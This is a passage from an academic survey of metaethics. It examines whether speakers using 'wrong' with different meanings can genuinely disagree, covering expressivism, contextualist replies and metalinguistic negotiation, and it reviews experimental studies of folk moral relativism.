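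Dogramaci is untroubled by this. If someone asks which concepts are the right ones to use, he says, the question contains our word "right", and whatever that word stands for settles the answer. He thinks there is no further question. Eklund calls this reaction complacent, though he says he may himself believe there is no further question. Whether the reaction is acceptable depends on what one wanted from realism. It is a large concession for someone who wanted to know that Ben is mistaken about meat, and not merely that he uses a different concept.

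### Why expressivism gives no new escape

Expressivists explain moral words by what people do with them, but Eklund argues that this doesn't help them rule out "ought\*". They can say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, since on their view that is itself a moral claim. But this lets them say only what mere realists say, and mere realism leaves the symmetry in place.

Perhaps everyone who thinks about what to do must have some concept with the role of Gibbard's "last ought before action". Eklund is willing to grant this for the sake of argument, but it doesn't follow that all such concepts have the same reference. Hare later tried to derive a form of consequentialism from the general features of moral judgement, and if he had succeeded, the role of moral words would have determined which acts are right. But a realist could use the same derivation. The more specific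 the role has to be for such a derivation to work, the easier it is to imagine a community whose words have a slightly different role.

Deflationism about truth offers a quicker argument for a shared reference. If calling a claim true just expresses the attitude that the claim itself expresses, then someone who approves of sparing the hen will call both "We ought to spare the hen" and "We ought\* to spare the hen" true. So what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do can't differ for her. Eklund accepts this reasoning for the sake of argument but thinks it useless to an ardent realist, because it reflects only one person's use of both words to express the same approval.

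Camil Golub, an expressivist, suggests settling the matter by ordinary moral argument. If the other community's concepts compete with ours, we can argue that our claims about what people ought to do are true and theirs are false. Eklund replies that we still need to know why theirs would be false. If the reason lies in how the world is or in the role of the word "ought", realists can appeal to it too.

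He does think expressivism might help someone who has given up on ardent realism. Once we know what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do, the remaining question may be practical rather than factual, and we answer it by making a decision. Clarke-Doane favours this view and argues that only a theory of this sort stops the regress. If someone claims that knowing what we ought to do settles what to do, we can ask whether it also settles\* it, but once we have formed an intention, nothing is left to settle. On this view, Ana and Ben could know everything about what is wrong and what is wrong\* and still have to decide what to cook.

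## Can people disagree if their claims do not conflict?

Suppose Ana's "wrong" and Ben's "wrong" do refer to different properties. A claim about Ana's code and a claim about Ben's can then both be true, so contextualists can't locate the disagreement in what the speakers literally say. But Ana and Ben could agree about which acts have each property and still disagree about what to cook, and many contextualists think their moral disagreement is roughly this kind of conflict.

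When Ana says that eating meat is wrong, Ben can naturally reply, "No, it isn't," and anyone listening would say that they disagree. This is a problem for every theory on which different speakers use the same moral sentence to say different things. Finlay (2017), in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, calls it the problem of lost disagreement. It goes back to Moore's argument from contradiction.

The objection assumes that people disagree only if their claims are inconsistent, and contextualists have mostly attacked that assumption. They then have to say what the disagreement consists in, and their answer should explain several things:

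- Ana and Ben feel that they are in conflict, as two people who say "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" do not.
- Ben can say "That's false" as well as "No".
- Other people can correctly report that Ana and Ben disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, even if the two have never met.

People can disagree without quarrelling. Plunkett and Sundell treat disagreement as a state people are in rather than an activity. They point out that the philosopher David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about philosophical method, though Hegel died long before Lewis was born.

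Finlay thinks most people have overlooked a similar problem with explaining agreement. Peter, a utilitarian, and Julia, who admires virtue, obviously agree when they both say that eating meat is wrong. But if each is talking about a different standard, either claim could be true while the other was false, so they haven't agreed on anything they said.

### A conflict over what to do

Harman suggested that a relativist can talk like a "quasi-absolutist", projecting her own code onto the world and speaking as if it were the one true morality, while admitting that this is only a way of speaking. If Ana and Ben both talk this way, Ana can call eating meat wrong and Ben can deny it without either of them mentioning a code, and they express opposed attitudes to eating meat.

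This gives Ben something to reject. But if people talk like quasi-absolutists whenever they argue about morality, the relative sense of "wrong" applies mainly to detached remarks about what some code forbids, and an expressivist could accept that.

Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, keep the relative sense of "right" and "wrong" and look for the conflict in the practical purpose of moral claims. Their first example does not involve moral codes. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer can block one shaft against a flood. All ten live if he blocks the shaft they are in, all ten die if he blocks the other, and nine live if he blocks neither. He has no idea where they are, so blocking a shaft would save 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 miners on average, and he concludes that he ought to block neither. A physicist then arrives with proof that the miners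 are in shaft A and tells him, "No, you ought to block shaft A."

Given what the rescuer knew, his conclusion was correct. Yet the physicist rejects it, and it would be odd for her to say, "Yes, that's true, but you ought to block shaft A." Björnsson and Finlay explain this by saying that the rescuer cares about the miners, not about what he ought to do given some particular body of information. Once better information arrives, nobody has any use for a claim based on the old information, so the physicist assesses his sentence as if he had had the new information when he said it. Similarly, when one person says, "I was told that Sally stole the money," and another answers, "Yes, that's true, she did," the answer confirms that Sally stole the money, not that the first person was told so.

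They apply the same explanation to moral codes. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, a fugitive slave, and readers think he is mistaken. Huck's belief may be true by the standard he accepts, but readers care about how people treat fugitive slaves, so checking whether Huck applied his own standard correctly would be "a perverse fixation on truth for truth's sake". Readers call his belief false because the sentence expressing it would be false by their own standard. Likewise, when Ben says "That's false" to Ana, he is rejecting the claim that eating meat is wrong by his own code.

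Ana and Ben can feel that they are in conflict even if their claims are compatible, because accepting a moral standard is partly a matter of wanting people to conform to it. Ana believes her code forbids the roast that Ben is about to serve, so accepting the code commits her to opposing the roast. She and Ben are then like Stevenson's friends who can't agree on how to spend the evening.

This also helps explain why Ben will say that Ana *thinks* eating meat is wrong but not that she *knows* it. Her code is the relevant one when he reports her belief, because he is describing her state of mind, but his own code is relevant when he says she knows something, because he also endorses it. "Might" works the same way. The physicist can say that the rescuer believes the miners might be in shaft B, but she won't say that he knows they might be.

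Björnsson and Finlay acknowledge that the comparison with the miners has a limit. The rescuer and the physicist both want to save lives, so the rescuer has every reason to give up his conclusion when she arrives. Ana has no such reason to treat Ben's code as an improvement on hers.

### "No" and "That's false"

McKenna argues in *Disagreeing about 'ought'* that conflicting attitudes don't explain how people use "ought". When Frank says that he loves haggis, Stephen can reply, "No way! Haggis is disgusting." Their attitudes clash, since neither could adopt the other's without giving up his own. But it would be bizarre for Stephen to say, "What you said is false." So a clash of attitudes can make "No" appropriate without making "That's false" appropriate, whereas "ought"-claims allow both replies.

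Björnsson and Finlay do give Ben something to call false, namely the claim that eating meat is wrong by Ben's code. But Ana doesn't dispute what Ben says about that claim. She knows perfectly well that his code permits eating meat. As McKenna sees it, their theory uses one thing to explain the disagreement and an unrelated thing to explain the word "false". (McKenna argues this for claims that depend on different information, and expects the same problem for claims that depend on different standards.)

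Finlay no longer thinks the 2010 explanation is enough by itself. If Ana says, "I prefer that we have Mexican food tonight," Ben can't answer "That's false" to convey that *he* doesn't prefer it, even though her sentence would be about his preference if he said it. Finlay also came to think that "That's false" should refer to something the other person actually put forward.

He now gives more weight to the idea that people don't notice that "wrong" is relative. Many moral disputes are about a single claim, as when two vegetarians argue about whether a dessert is permissible, and it is often hard to tell these from disputes that come from a difference in standards. Ana and Ben can feel that they are in conflict, so they naturally assume that one is denying what the other asserted. Nobody makes this mistake about "I", which is why "That's false" sounds odd in the conversation about Mexican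 food.

In 2010 Björnsson and Finlay had recommended their own explanation as more charitable than one that attributes this sort of blindness to speakers. The new explanation has the drawback of implying that Ben is confused about what Ana has said whenever he calls her claim false, and that so is anyone else who rejects a moral claim that depends on a different standard. Kaplan's remark about "I" showed that competent speakers can be ignorant of what someone has said. But people who hear "I" know the rule for the word and lack only the speaker's identity, whereas speakers who are blind to the relativity of "wrong" don't recognise the rule for that word.

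### Negotiating what to call wrong

Plunkett and Sundell think that Ana and Ben may be disagreeing about how to use the word. They first show that people can disagree even when both their sentences are literally true. One person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another replies, "No, it has two." On a common analysis of number words, "one" literally means at least one, so both sentences are true. But the first speaker conveys that there is exactly one proton, and the second corrects this mistake.

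These two speakers mean the same thing by their words, but in other cases the meanings differ as well. Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and both may be speaking truly, because they may have different thresholds for "spicy". But each is also pressing the other to switch thresholds. It matters who succeeds, because cooks are reluctant to add spice to a dish that everyone in the kitchen calls spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how people should use a word, carried on by using that word.

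In the same way, Ana and Ben could be negotiating how to use "wrong", with Ana promoting a use that covers eating meat and Ben resisting it. They have more at stake than the cooks, because people avoid what they call wrong and blame others for doing it. This reading also explains "That's false" better than a mere clash of attitudes does, since people arguing about how to use a word often call each other's statements false.

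Finlay accepts that moral arguments often involve negotiation, but doubts that this is the disagreement that needed explaining. Ana and Ben seem to disagree about eating meat, not about how to talk about it. Finlay also imagines two separate conversations. In one, Jeremy tells John that one ought not to tell the truth to axe-wielding maniacs. In the other, Immanuel tells Gottfried that one ought to. Jeremy and Immanuel disagree about what to do when they meet a maniac, though neither need have any opinion about how the other should talk to his friend.

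People can also disagree about how someone should talk without disagreeing about the moral question. Suppose two opponents of a politician hear him say that undocumented immigrants ought to be rounded up. One wants him to keep talking like this because it alienates reasonable voters, while the other wants him to stop because it raises racial tension. This doesn't mean they disagree about whether anyone ought to be rounded up. Marques similarly concludes in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiation, in which people dispute how a word should be used, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine evaluative dispute.

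Plunkett and Sundell have an answer to the case of the separate conversations. On their view, the important question is which concept should guide people in deciding how to treat one another and what to hold one another responsible for, rather than which sound to make. Jeremy and Immanuel could have opposed views about that even if they never met or had no language in common.

But a moral standard covers many kinds of act. Finlay objects that if Jeremy and Immanuel disagree only about which standard to use, then Jeremy would disagree with Immanuel about maniacs just as much if he had never mentioned them and had said instead that magistrates should sometimes convict the innocent. The answer also doesn't explain how Peter and Julia can agree about meat while wanting different standards.

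### The case for a shared meaning

In *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh use Plunkett and Sundell's own reasoning against them. In the example, two people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One accepts a United Nations definition, which counts inflicting severe suffering to punish someone or get information as torture. The other accepts the Bush administration's definition, which requires pain as severe as that of death or organ failure. Plunkett and Sundell treat the different ways these people apply "torture" as evidence that they mean different things by it. They say the two people disagree about which concept should play the role that "torture" has in debates about prisoners.

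But people also differ about what that role is. One person may think the word should protect human dignity, while another gives more weight to public security or to how the enemy treats its own prisoners. If differences in how people apply a word show that they mean different things by it, then these differences show that they have different roles in mind. The same problem would then arise again, because the two people would be talking about different roles instead of disagreeing about one. Plunkett and Sundell could reply that the roles need only be similar enough for the two views to compete. But they would have to explain how similar that is, and critics could ask why the same tolerance shouldn't apply to the meaning of "torture".

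Schroeter and colleagues also give a positive argument for shared meaning. If what a person meant by "torture" depended only on how he applied the word, he could make it true that torture is handing out candy to prisoners, just by adopting that definition. Ordinary speakers don't treat their definitions this way. Someone who denies that waterboarding is torture may change his mind when he learns how it affects people years later. He will think he has found out something about torture, not that he has started talking about something else. He also expects that other people can correct him, because he takes himself to be talking about the same thing they are.

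Not every word works this way. We can call a racehorse an athlete at the racecourse and leave it off a list of great athletes elsewhere, because very little depends on where we draw the line. A great deal depends on how we apply legal and moral words, because people use them to settle rules that are supposed to hold for everyone. These words therefore need to apply to the same things from one conversation to the next. Schroeter and colleagues conclude that we should presume such words have a shared meaning unless we find strong reasons not to.

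Schroeter and colleagues also suspect that sincere people stop negotiating how to use a word once they realise that they are doing it. For example, US senators once argued about whether measures such as eldercare counted as "infrastructure". Both sides knew that the real issue was whether to pass the measures, and Schroeter and colleagues think that more honest participants would soon have argued about that instead.

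How well this applies to Ana depends on how she regards her own code. If she would count it as progress to discover that she had been mistaken about animals, she doesn't treat her code as settling what "wrong" means. But she may be more attached to the ban on killing animals than to using the word as other people do, and Schroeter and colleagues accept that such a commitment can defeat the presumption. Their argument also gives no special support to realism, since they allow that the shared meaning might be expressivist or relativist.

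Disputes about metaethics may be even harder to treat as negotiations. In the thought experiment called second-order Moral Twin Earth, the two sides disagree about whether realism about normative matters is true. Some philosophers hold that the sides in such a metaphysical dispute are recommending concepts to each other. But if one side consists of ardent realists, they think that reality favours some normative concepts whatever anybody recommends. They don't mean this as a recommendation, and they wouldn't withdraw it on learning that another set of concepts was more useful. Calling the dispute a negotiation therefore replaces the claim their opponents deny with a different one. Ana and Ben may still be negotiating, but negotiation can't be the general explanation of how people disagree without a shared subject.

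### Many claims at once, or one question

Perhaps Ana makes more than one claim when she says that eating meat is wrong. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies proposed something like this for "might". As Björnsson and Finlay describe the proposal, a remark introduces a "cloud" of propositions, and listeners respond to the strongest one they are able to accept or reject. If Ana says that the keys might be in the car, she could mean that this is possible given what she knows, or given what everyone in the room knows. Ben has just searched the car without finding the keys, so he rejects the second claim, which is stronger.

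Contextualists can say the same about "wrong". Where people with many codes live together, the conversation may not settle whose code Ana is talking about. Her sentence then puts forward the claim that eating meat violates her code, the claim that it violates Ben's, and perhaps others. Ben rejects the claim about his own code. Ana's remark put that claim forward, so Ben's reply meets Finlay's demand that "That's false" should refer to something the other speaker offered.

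The rule for choosing a proposition doesn't carry over as easily to moral codes. Whatever is possible given everything the group knows is also possible given what Ana knows, so the claim about the group is stronger. But an act can violate either Ana's code or Ben's without violating the other, so neither claim is stronger, and Ben can't use the rule to choose which one to answer. He also knows that the claim about Ana's code is true, so we need to explain why he doesn't say yes to it. A contextualist can reply that Ben responds to the claim that matters for what people are going to do. But then the practical conflict explains the disagreement, and the cloud only supplies a proposition for "That's false" to refer to.

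Björkholm (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, looks for what speakers have in common in the question they are trying to answer. Participants in a conversation mutually assume that this question is part of the conversation's background. When conservatives and progressives argue about abortion, they may mean different things by "wrong" and still presuppose the same question, and what each side asserts is a possible answer to it. Björkholm describes the question as opaque and says the speakers cannot resolve it.

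Ana and Ben do seem to share a question. Neither thinks that there are two separate inquiries, one into each code, and Ben would find it strange if Ana thanked him for telling her about his. But it is hard to say what the shared question is. If it is what Ana's code forbids, Ben's claim about his own code doesn't answer it. If it is what the correct code forbids, it would be simpler to say, as aspirational contextualists do, that both speakers are making claims about the correct code. And if the speakers wrongly assume that there is a single question, their disagreement depends on a mistake, much as Finlay's later explanation makes the aptness of "That's false" depend on one. It is also hard to see how a question that belongs to a conversation could explain disagreement between people who have never spoken to each other.

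### Why the replies have convinced so few

Contextualism remains unpopular despite these replies. When Finlay polled the audience at a metaethics workshop in 2016, he estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of those who responded had any sympathy for theories on which moral claims vary in content. He thinks philosophers who aren't already contextualists see the replies as a desperate attempt to save a theory. The replies also look needlessly complicated compared with the simple explanation that Ben denies what Ana says.

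Finlay adds that contextualists now have too many explanations of how people can disagree when their claims do not conflict. Ana and Ben may disagree about what to cook, how to use a word and which standard to accept. Critics want to know which of these, if any, is the disagreement about whether eating meat is wrong.

Contextualists have some evidence that disagreement doesn't always involve conflicting claims. If one claim is inconsistent with another, the second must also be inconsistent with the first, but one person can seem to disagree with another who doesn't seem to disagree with her. Experiments by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe also suggest that people sometimes see a disagreement without thinking that at least one side must be incorrect.

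Finlay prefers to explain moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes towards the act. Jeremy and Immanuel have opposing attitudes towards lying to maniacs even if they never meet, and Peter and Julia both oppose eating meat, whatever their reasons. So this account explains agreement as well as disagreement, which the appeal to negotiation doesn't.

### Clashes without disagreement, and disagreement without a clash

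People can have conflicting attitudes without disagreeing morally. If Ana and Ben both want the last ticket to a concert, their wishes conflict, but they needn't disagree about anything. Björnsson and Finlay mention a better example, which they credit to Michael Ridge. Someone may hope that a political opponent will do something that proves him morally unfit for office, while the opponent's supporters hope that he won't. The two sides have conflicting attitudes to the same act, but they agree that it would be wrong.

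We could require the attitudes to come from the moral standards the speakers accept. This excludes the cases of the ticket and the political opponent, but it brings back the moral attitude problem, because we have to say what it means to accept a standard as a moral one. A person might want everybody to follow the rule "Give me money" without thinking it is a moral rule.

A clash of attitudes towards the act doesn't seem necessary for disagreement either. Björnsson's case of neutrality, in which one party doesn't care whether the act happens, counts against this account as it did against Stevenson's. Ben says only that eating meat isn't wrong, and he may not mind if everybody gives it up. This difficulty is easy to miss in Finlay's examples because they usually set "ought" against "ought not", so that one speaker favours the act and the other opposes it. A speaker who merely denies that an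 act is wrong may not favour it.

A defender could count indifference as a clashing attitude, since nobody can be both opposed to eating meat and indifferent to it. But Frank loves haggis, and plenty of people are indifferent to it. Their attitudes would clash with his in the same way, yet it would be strange to say that they all disagree with him. So weakening the requirement enough to include Ben also lets in many clashes that aren't disagreements.

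Björnsson and Finlay compare moral claims to imperatives, which suggests a better answer. When Ana calls eating meat wrong, she is demanding that people not do it as well as expressing her dislike of it, and Ben refuses the demand. He can refuse it even if he never eats meat, just as someone who never goes out in the evening can object to a curfew. People who merely love haggis don't demand that others love it too, so people who are indifferent to it have no demand to refuse.

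This fits Ana and Ben quite well, but it makes them clash over the demand rather than the act. Ben doesn't mind people avoiding meat, but he objects to a rule that requires it. Their dispute is then at least partly about which rules to accept, a description Finlay resisted when others proposed it. If he accepts it, he has to explain again how Peter and Julia can agree about meat while accepting different rules. He could say that they make the same demand for different reasons. That seems right, but an expressivist would say the same, and would add that the demand is what "wrong" means.

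### From disagreement to meaning

Ana and Ben's disagreement doesn't by itself show that they mean the same thing by "wrong", because the cooks disagree about the chili while using "spicy" with different thresholds. Ben's ability to say "No" is also weak evidence, since Stephen can say it about haggis. "That's false" is somewhat better evidence, because it isn't an appropriate reply when people's tastes merely clash, but people negotiating over a word can say it too.

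Plunkett and Sundell accept the narrower inference that if one person literally asserts what another denies, the two very probably mean the same thing by their words. But inconsistent claims don't guarantee shared meaning. If one person says that John isn't tall for a philosopher and another says that he is tall for a basketball player, they can't both be right, yet they use "tall" with different contents. The more serious limitation is that we can't observe that Ana and Ben have made inconsistent claims. We have to infer it from how they talk and argue, which the rival explanations also try to account for.

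The most useful evidence may be whether the speakers keep disagreeing after they have explained themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben each describe their code in full and agree about what it forbids. People who found that they had different thresholds for "tall" in mind would usually stop arguing here. The cooks would stop discussing the word "spicy" and argue about how much spice to add. If Ana and Ben still ask whether eating meat is wrong, and each takes seriously that their own code may be mistaken, we have fairly good reason to think they mean the same thing by "wrong". This is an inference to the best explanation, and it can fail if they are both confused about their own word.

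Ana and Ben's disagreement also doesn't show that "wrong" refers to one property. They could behave this way because both are trying to describe a single property, because they use the word to make and refuse the same demands, or because they are judging the same proposition by two different codes. To rule out the last two explanations, a realist needs a theory of reference as well as the disagreement.

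## What ordinary speakers say about moral disputes

Nobody can tell by listening whether Ana's and Ben's claims are inconsistent, but researchers can ask ordinary people whether both could be correct. Moore thought the answer was plain, and the straightforward argument relies on the assumption that people treat moral disputes much like factual ones. Psychologists and philosophers have surveyed people on this over the past two decades, and the answers vary more than Moore would have expected.

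### Facts, morals and tastes

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) first studied 50 Princeton undergraduates. The students rated their agreement with 26 statements on a scale from 1 to 6, and said whether each statement was true, false or an opinion. Some statements were factual, such as that Boston is further north than Los Angeles, and others concerned ethics, social conventions or taste. The experimenter then picked five statements that the student felt strongly about, two of them ethical, and said that somebody else had disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was "surely mistaken", that possibly neither was mistaken, that the student might be mistaken, or "other".

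Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score. Students scored 3 if they treated a statement as true or false and thought that somebody was mistaken, 1 if they called it an opinion and thought that neither person had to be mistaken, and 2 if they gave one answer of each kind. Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical ones 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the first question with "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?" Ethical statements then averaged 2.60, which wasn't significantly below the 2.70 for factual ones.

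In the second experiment, 70 per cent of the ethical responses got the top score, compared with half in the first. But only the question about mistakes bears on whether Ana and Ben could both be correct. On that question, students said somebody was mistaken in 67 of 100 ethical cases in the first experiment and 111 of 152 in the second. The students had strong views on all of these issues.

The answers also depended on the issue. In the first experiment, 61 per cent called it true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad. Only 2 per cent called it true that abortion is permissible, although participants on average leaned towards agreeing that it is. Only 13 of the 50 students classified all eight ethical statements in the same way. But people may call a belief an opinion just because it is controversial, and an opinion can be true.

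### From a classmate to a Pentar

Goodwin and Darley's students had no reason to think that the other person came from a different culture. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that this affected the students' answers. Similarly, Americans might say that anyone who denies that January is a winter month must be mistaken, but change their minds when reminded that January is a summer month in Australia.

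In one study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong, but someone else thinks it is permissible. For one group, this second person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For another, it was a Mamilon, a member of an imaginary warrior tribe in the Amazon. For the third, it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated the statement that "at least one of them must be wrong" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

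Sarkissian and colleagues ran five more studies to find out why. When 61 students saw all three cases side by side, they still gave different answers, which suggests that they didn't see the difference as a mistake. A sample of 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern, though more weakly. Another study varied whether Horace and Dylan were American or Algerian. This had no overall effect, so the students were responding to who was judging the act, rather than just assuming that different rules apply to people in different places.

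The students weren't relativists about everything either. At Duke University, 88 students considered a disagreement between a Mamilon and a classmate. The average was 3.3 when the dispute was moral, for example about a man who robs the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, and 5.5 when it was about whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, added a question about disagreement. In their story, Jim overhears Sam say that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and interrupts: "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In the other versions, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial takes Sam's place. Some of the 248 participants rated whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect, and the rest rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No".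 A second experiment, with 521 people, left out the word "No" and asked directly whether the speakers disagree. The averages, again on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Statement | Same culture | Other culture | Extraterrestrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one must be incorrect (first experiment) | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Saying "No" was appropriate (first experiment) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| At least one must be incorrect (second experiment) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
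| The speakers disagree (second experiment) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

As the speakers become less alike, people are less inclined to say that one of them must be incorrect, but they still say that the two disagree. A third experiment found no such gap between the two judgments when Jim overheard one extraterrestrial tell another about Napoleon's helicopter and objected. Khoo and Knobe conclude that a theory of moral language shouldn't treat every moral disagreement as a conflict between inconsistent claims. If they are right, the Moral Twin Earth argument can no longer rely on the premise that speakers can't really disagree when their words refer to different properties. Suarez (2021) uses their results to make this objection in *Theory-Indexed Moral Contextualism*.

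The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so nobody said both that the speakers disagree and that neither need be incorrect. The averages for the other human culture were also above the midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly towards thinking that one speaker must be incorrect. The average fell below 4 only for the extraterrestrial, and only in the first of these two experiments.

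Khoo and Knobe also explain how people could disagree without making inconsistent claims. On a common view of conversation, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, which is what everyone in the conversation accepts. If Nate says that the capital of Delaware is Dover and Halley says it isn't, they disagree because the people in the conversation can't accept both proposals. Proposals can also conflict when nobody has claimed anything, as when Stevenson's friends propose different plans for the evening. Khoo and Knobe think that someone who makes a moral claim also proposes norms for the conversation. Ana proposes norms that forbid eating meat, and Ben rejects her proposal.

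To extend this account beyond people who are talking to each other, Khoo and Knobe suggest that two people who have never spoken disagree if one is disposed to reject what the other would say. Disagreement could then be one-sided. If Sue is mistaken about Jim's surname but would defer to him, he disagrees with her but she doesn't disagree with him. The suggestion correctly implies that Finlay's Jeremy and Immanuel disagree, since each would reject the other's claims about maniacs. But presumably they would reject those claims *because* they already disagree.

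### Which accounts predict these answers?

Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, argues that contextualism explains the surveys best. The accounts make different predictions about whether at least one speaker must be incorrect:

| Account | Two classmates | A classmate and a Pentar |
|---|---|---|
| Univocal | Yes | Yes |
| Contextualist, with the community's standard | Yes | No |
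| Contextualist, with the correct standard | Yes | Yes |
| Expressivist, if moral claims can't be true or false | No | No |
| Expressivist, if "incorrect" expresses disagreement | Yes | Yes |
| Truth-relativist | Yes | Yes |

Only the version of contextualism that uses the community's standard predicts a change from yes to no. If the speaker's own standard counted instead, two classmates with different personal codes could both be correct. However, participants may have assumed that the classmates shared a code and that one of them had misapplied it.

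According to truth relativism, people assess both claims by their own code. The participants' codes presumably forbid stabbing strangers, so they should have judged the Pentar's claim false, regardless of how the Pentar was raised. Brogaard's perspectivalism fits the surveys better because, on that view, the truth of each remark depends on the speaker's code, so both the classmate and the Pentar can have spoken truly. The surveys therefore don't favour contextualism over every theory on which moral claims have a shared content.

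Contemporary expressivists mostly want to justify the way people talk about moral truth and error, so they tend to make the same predictions as realists. An expressivist could instead say that people who call two judgements compatible are expressing tolerance of the combination. Beebe replies that this view fits any pattern of answers and doesn't explain why people are more tolerant of a Pentar than of a classmate.

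The results also fit Khoo and Knobe's own theory imperfectly. As Beebe describes the theory, if neither speaker gives way, it may be indeterminate which norms govern the conversation, and then neither claim is true or false. That would explain why neither speaker need be incorrect. But the experimenters offered the alternative that both could be correct, and in this case neither speaker would be correct.

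### How the issue and the wording change the answers

Some of the variation is unrelated to culture. In *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments* (2014), Beebe gave students at the University at Buffalo a simpler choice. If someone disagreed with them about a claim, could both people be correct, or must at least one be mistaken? Among 192 students, "at least one must be mistaken" made up 64 per cent of answers for factual claims, 34 per cent for ethical claims and 10 per cent for matters of taste.

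Small changes to the task changed the ethical figure. It fell from 34 to 29 per cent when another group of students first rated how much people in their society disagree about each issue. It rose to 43 per cent when the opponent was a particular student, such as Madeline B., a senior who studies biology. In an online study with 360 participants and three ethical claims, the figure was 46 per cent without a picture of the opponent and between 60 and 67 per cent with a picture of a face. Whether the face looked trustworthy or threatening made no significant difference.

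In the last of these studies, 160 people were told what a chief executive believed about harming the environment, and asked whether the executive and someone who disagreed could both be correct. Participants were more likely to say that one of the two must be mistaken if the executive's company polluted than if it protected the environment. The share who said so was highest, at 75 per cent, when the company polluted and the executive saw nothing wrong with it.

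Beebe reports related patterns from China, Poland, Ecuador and the United States. In all four countries, people were more likely to say someone must be mistaken when they held a strong opinion, when they thought society largely agreed, and when the claim was about wrongdoing rather than good deeds. He explains these patterns by the norms people take for granted in a conversation. In his view, people with strong opinions resist changes to those norms and so assume they are settled, while people with weak opinions are more willing to think they are unsettled.

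But a realist can explain most of this without contextualism. People hesitate to call others mistaken when they are unsure of their own view, and they are less sure of a view when few others share it. It is also hard to believe that a photograph changes which property "wrong" stands for. For factual claims, such as whether New York is further north than Los Angeles or whether the number of stars is even, about a third of the answers allowed that both people could be correct. Nobody would conclude from this that the meaning of "even" depends on context. Some people evidently answer without thinking about whether the two claims are consistent.

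Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to reduce such misunderstandings by offering more options and more explanation. They first taught participants to distinguish moral claims from claims about the nature of morality, and tested whether they had understood. Participants then chose among several theories. Moral facts might be independent of what anyone thinks, might depend on God's will, on what most people in a culture believe or on what individuals believe, or might not exist. Another option was that moral remarks only express feelings. In other tasks, participants chose the best metaphor for morality, such as discoveries or cultural inventions, and the domain it most resembles, such as science, religion or personal taste.

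Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral sentence depends both on their own beliefs and on the dominant beliefs in their culture. These results are less favorable to realism than those of the earlier surveys, in which people often gave objectivist answers about some issues and not others. However, the longer instructions gave participants a lesson in metaethics, so they may have reported which theory sounded best to them rather than how they use the word "wrong".

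Recent publications don't describe a consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) says that people's intuitions about moral relativism vary widely. Moss (2025) points out that researchers use different names for the same positions and the same names for different ones, which makes their results harder to compare.

### What "incorrect" might mean

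The early researchers thought they were measuring belief in objective moral truth. Beebe, who used to interpret his own surveys this way, now thinks nearly all of them were measuring something else. If two Americans disagree about which side of the road people should drive on in their country, one of them must be mistaken, even though the rule is only a convention. Likewise, a committed cultural relativist should say that if two classmates disagree about Dylan, one of them must be mistaken. So the surveys can show at most whether people think two claims exclude each other. That question is more relevant to Ana and Ben, but the word "incorrect" can still mislead people about it.

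When asked whether one side of a dispute must be wrong, some people might take the question to be about evidence. Someone who has never read a history book could have good reasons for a false belief about Napoleon. Sarkissian and colleagues therefore divided 90 students between two questions about conflicting beliefs. Some were asked whether at least one belief must be incorrect, and others whether at least one person must lack good reason for their belief. Average agreement with the first was 2.9 for moral disputes and 4.7 for factual ones. The order was reversed for the second, at 4.4 for moral disputes and 3.0 for factual ones. The students were evidently distinguishing truth from evidence.

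The students may also have been thinking about blame, which is harder to rule out. The original question asked whether someone must be "wrong", a word that can mean "mistaken" or "morally at fault", and it came straight after a story about a murdered child. A student might hesitate to call a Pentar wrong because it can't help its psychology. The later studies found a similar pattern with "incorrect", so the ambiguity of "wrong" can't be the whole explanation, although "incorrect" can also sound like a reproach.

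Another possible explanation is tolerance, since American students may think it rude to condemn the values of other cultures. The Singapore study was partly a response to this worry. The Duke students were also willing to say that someone must be wrong when a Mamilon believed that pasta grows on trees. But tolerance could still explain their answers about morality, because people often learn to respect other cultures' moral views, and few learn to respect false beliefs about plain facts.

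A Pentar, which cares mainly about pentagons, may not feel guilt or blame anyone, so it isn't obvious that we should translate any of its words as "morally wrong". Participants may have assumed that the Pentar meant something else, perhaps that stabbing a passer-by doesn't reduce the number of pentagons. Most realists could accept this, and Dogramaci already suspects the same of some distant human communities. So although this case produced the strongest evidence for variation, it counts least against the univocal view.

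### Are these judgements evidence about meaning?

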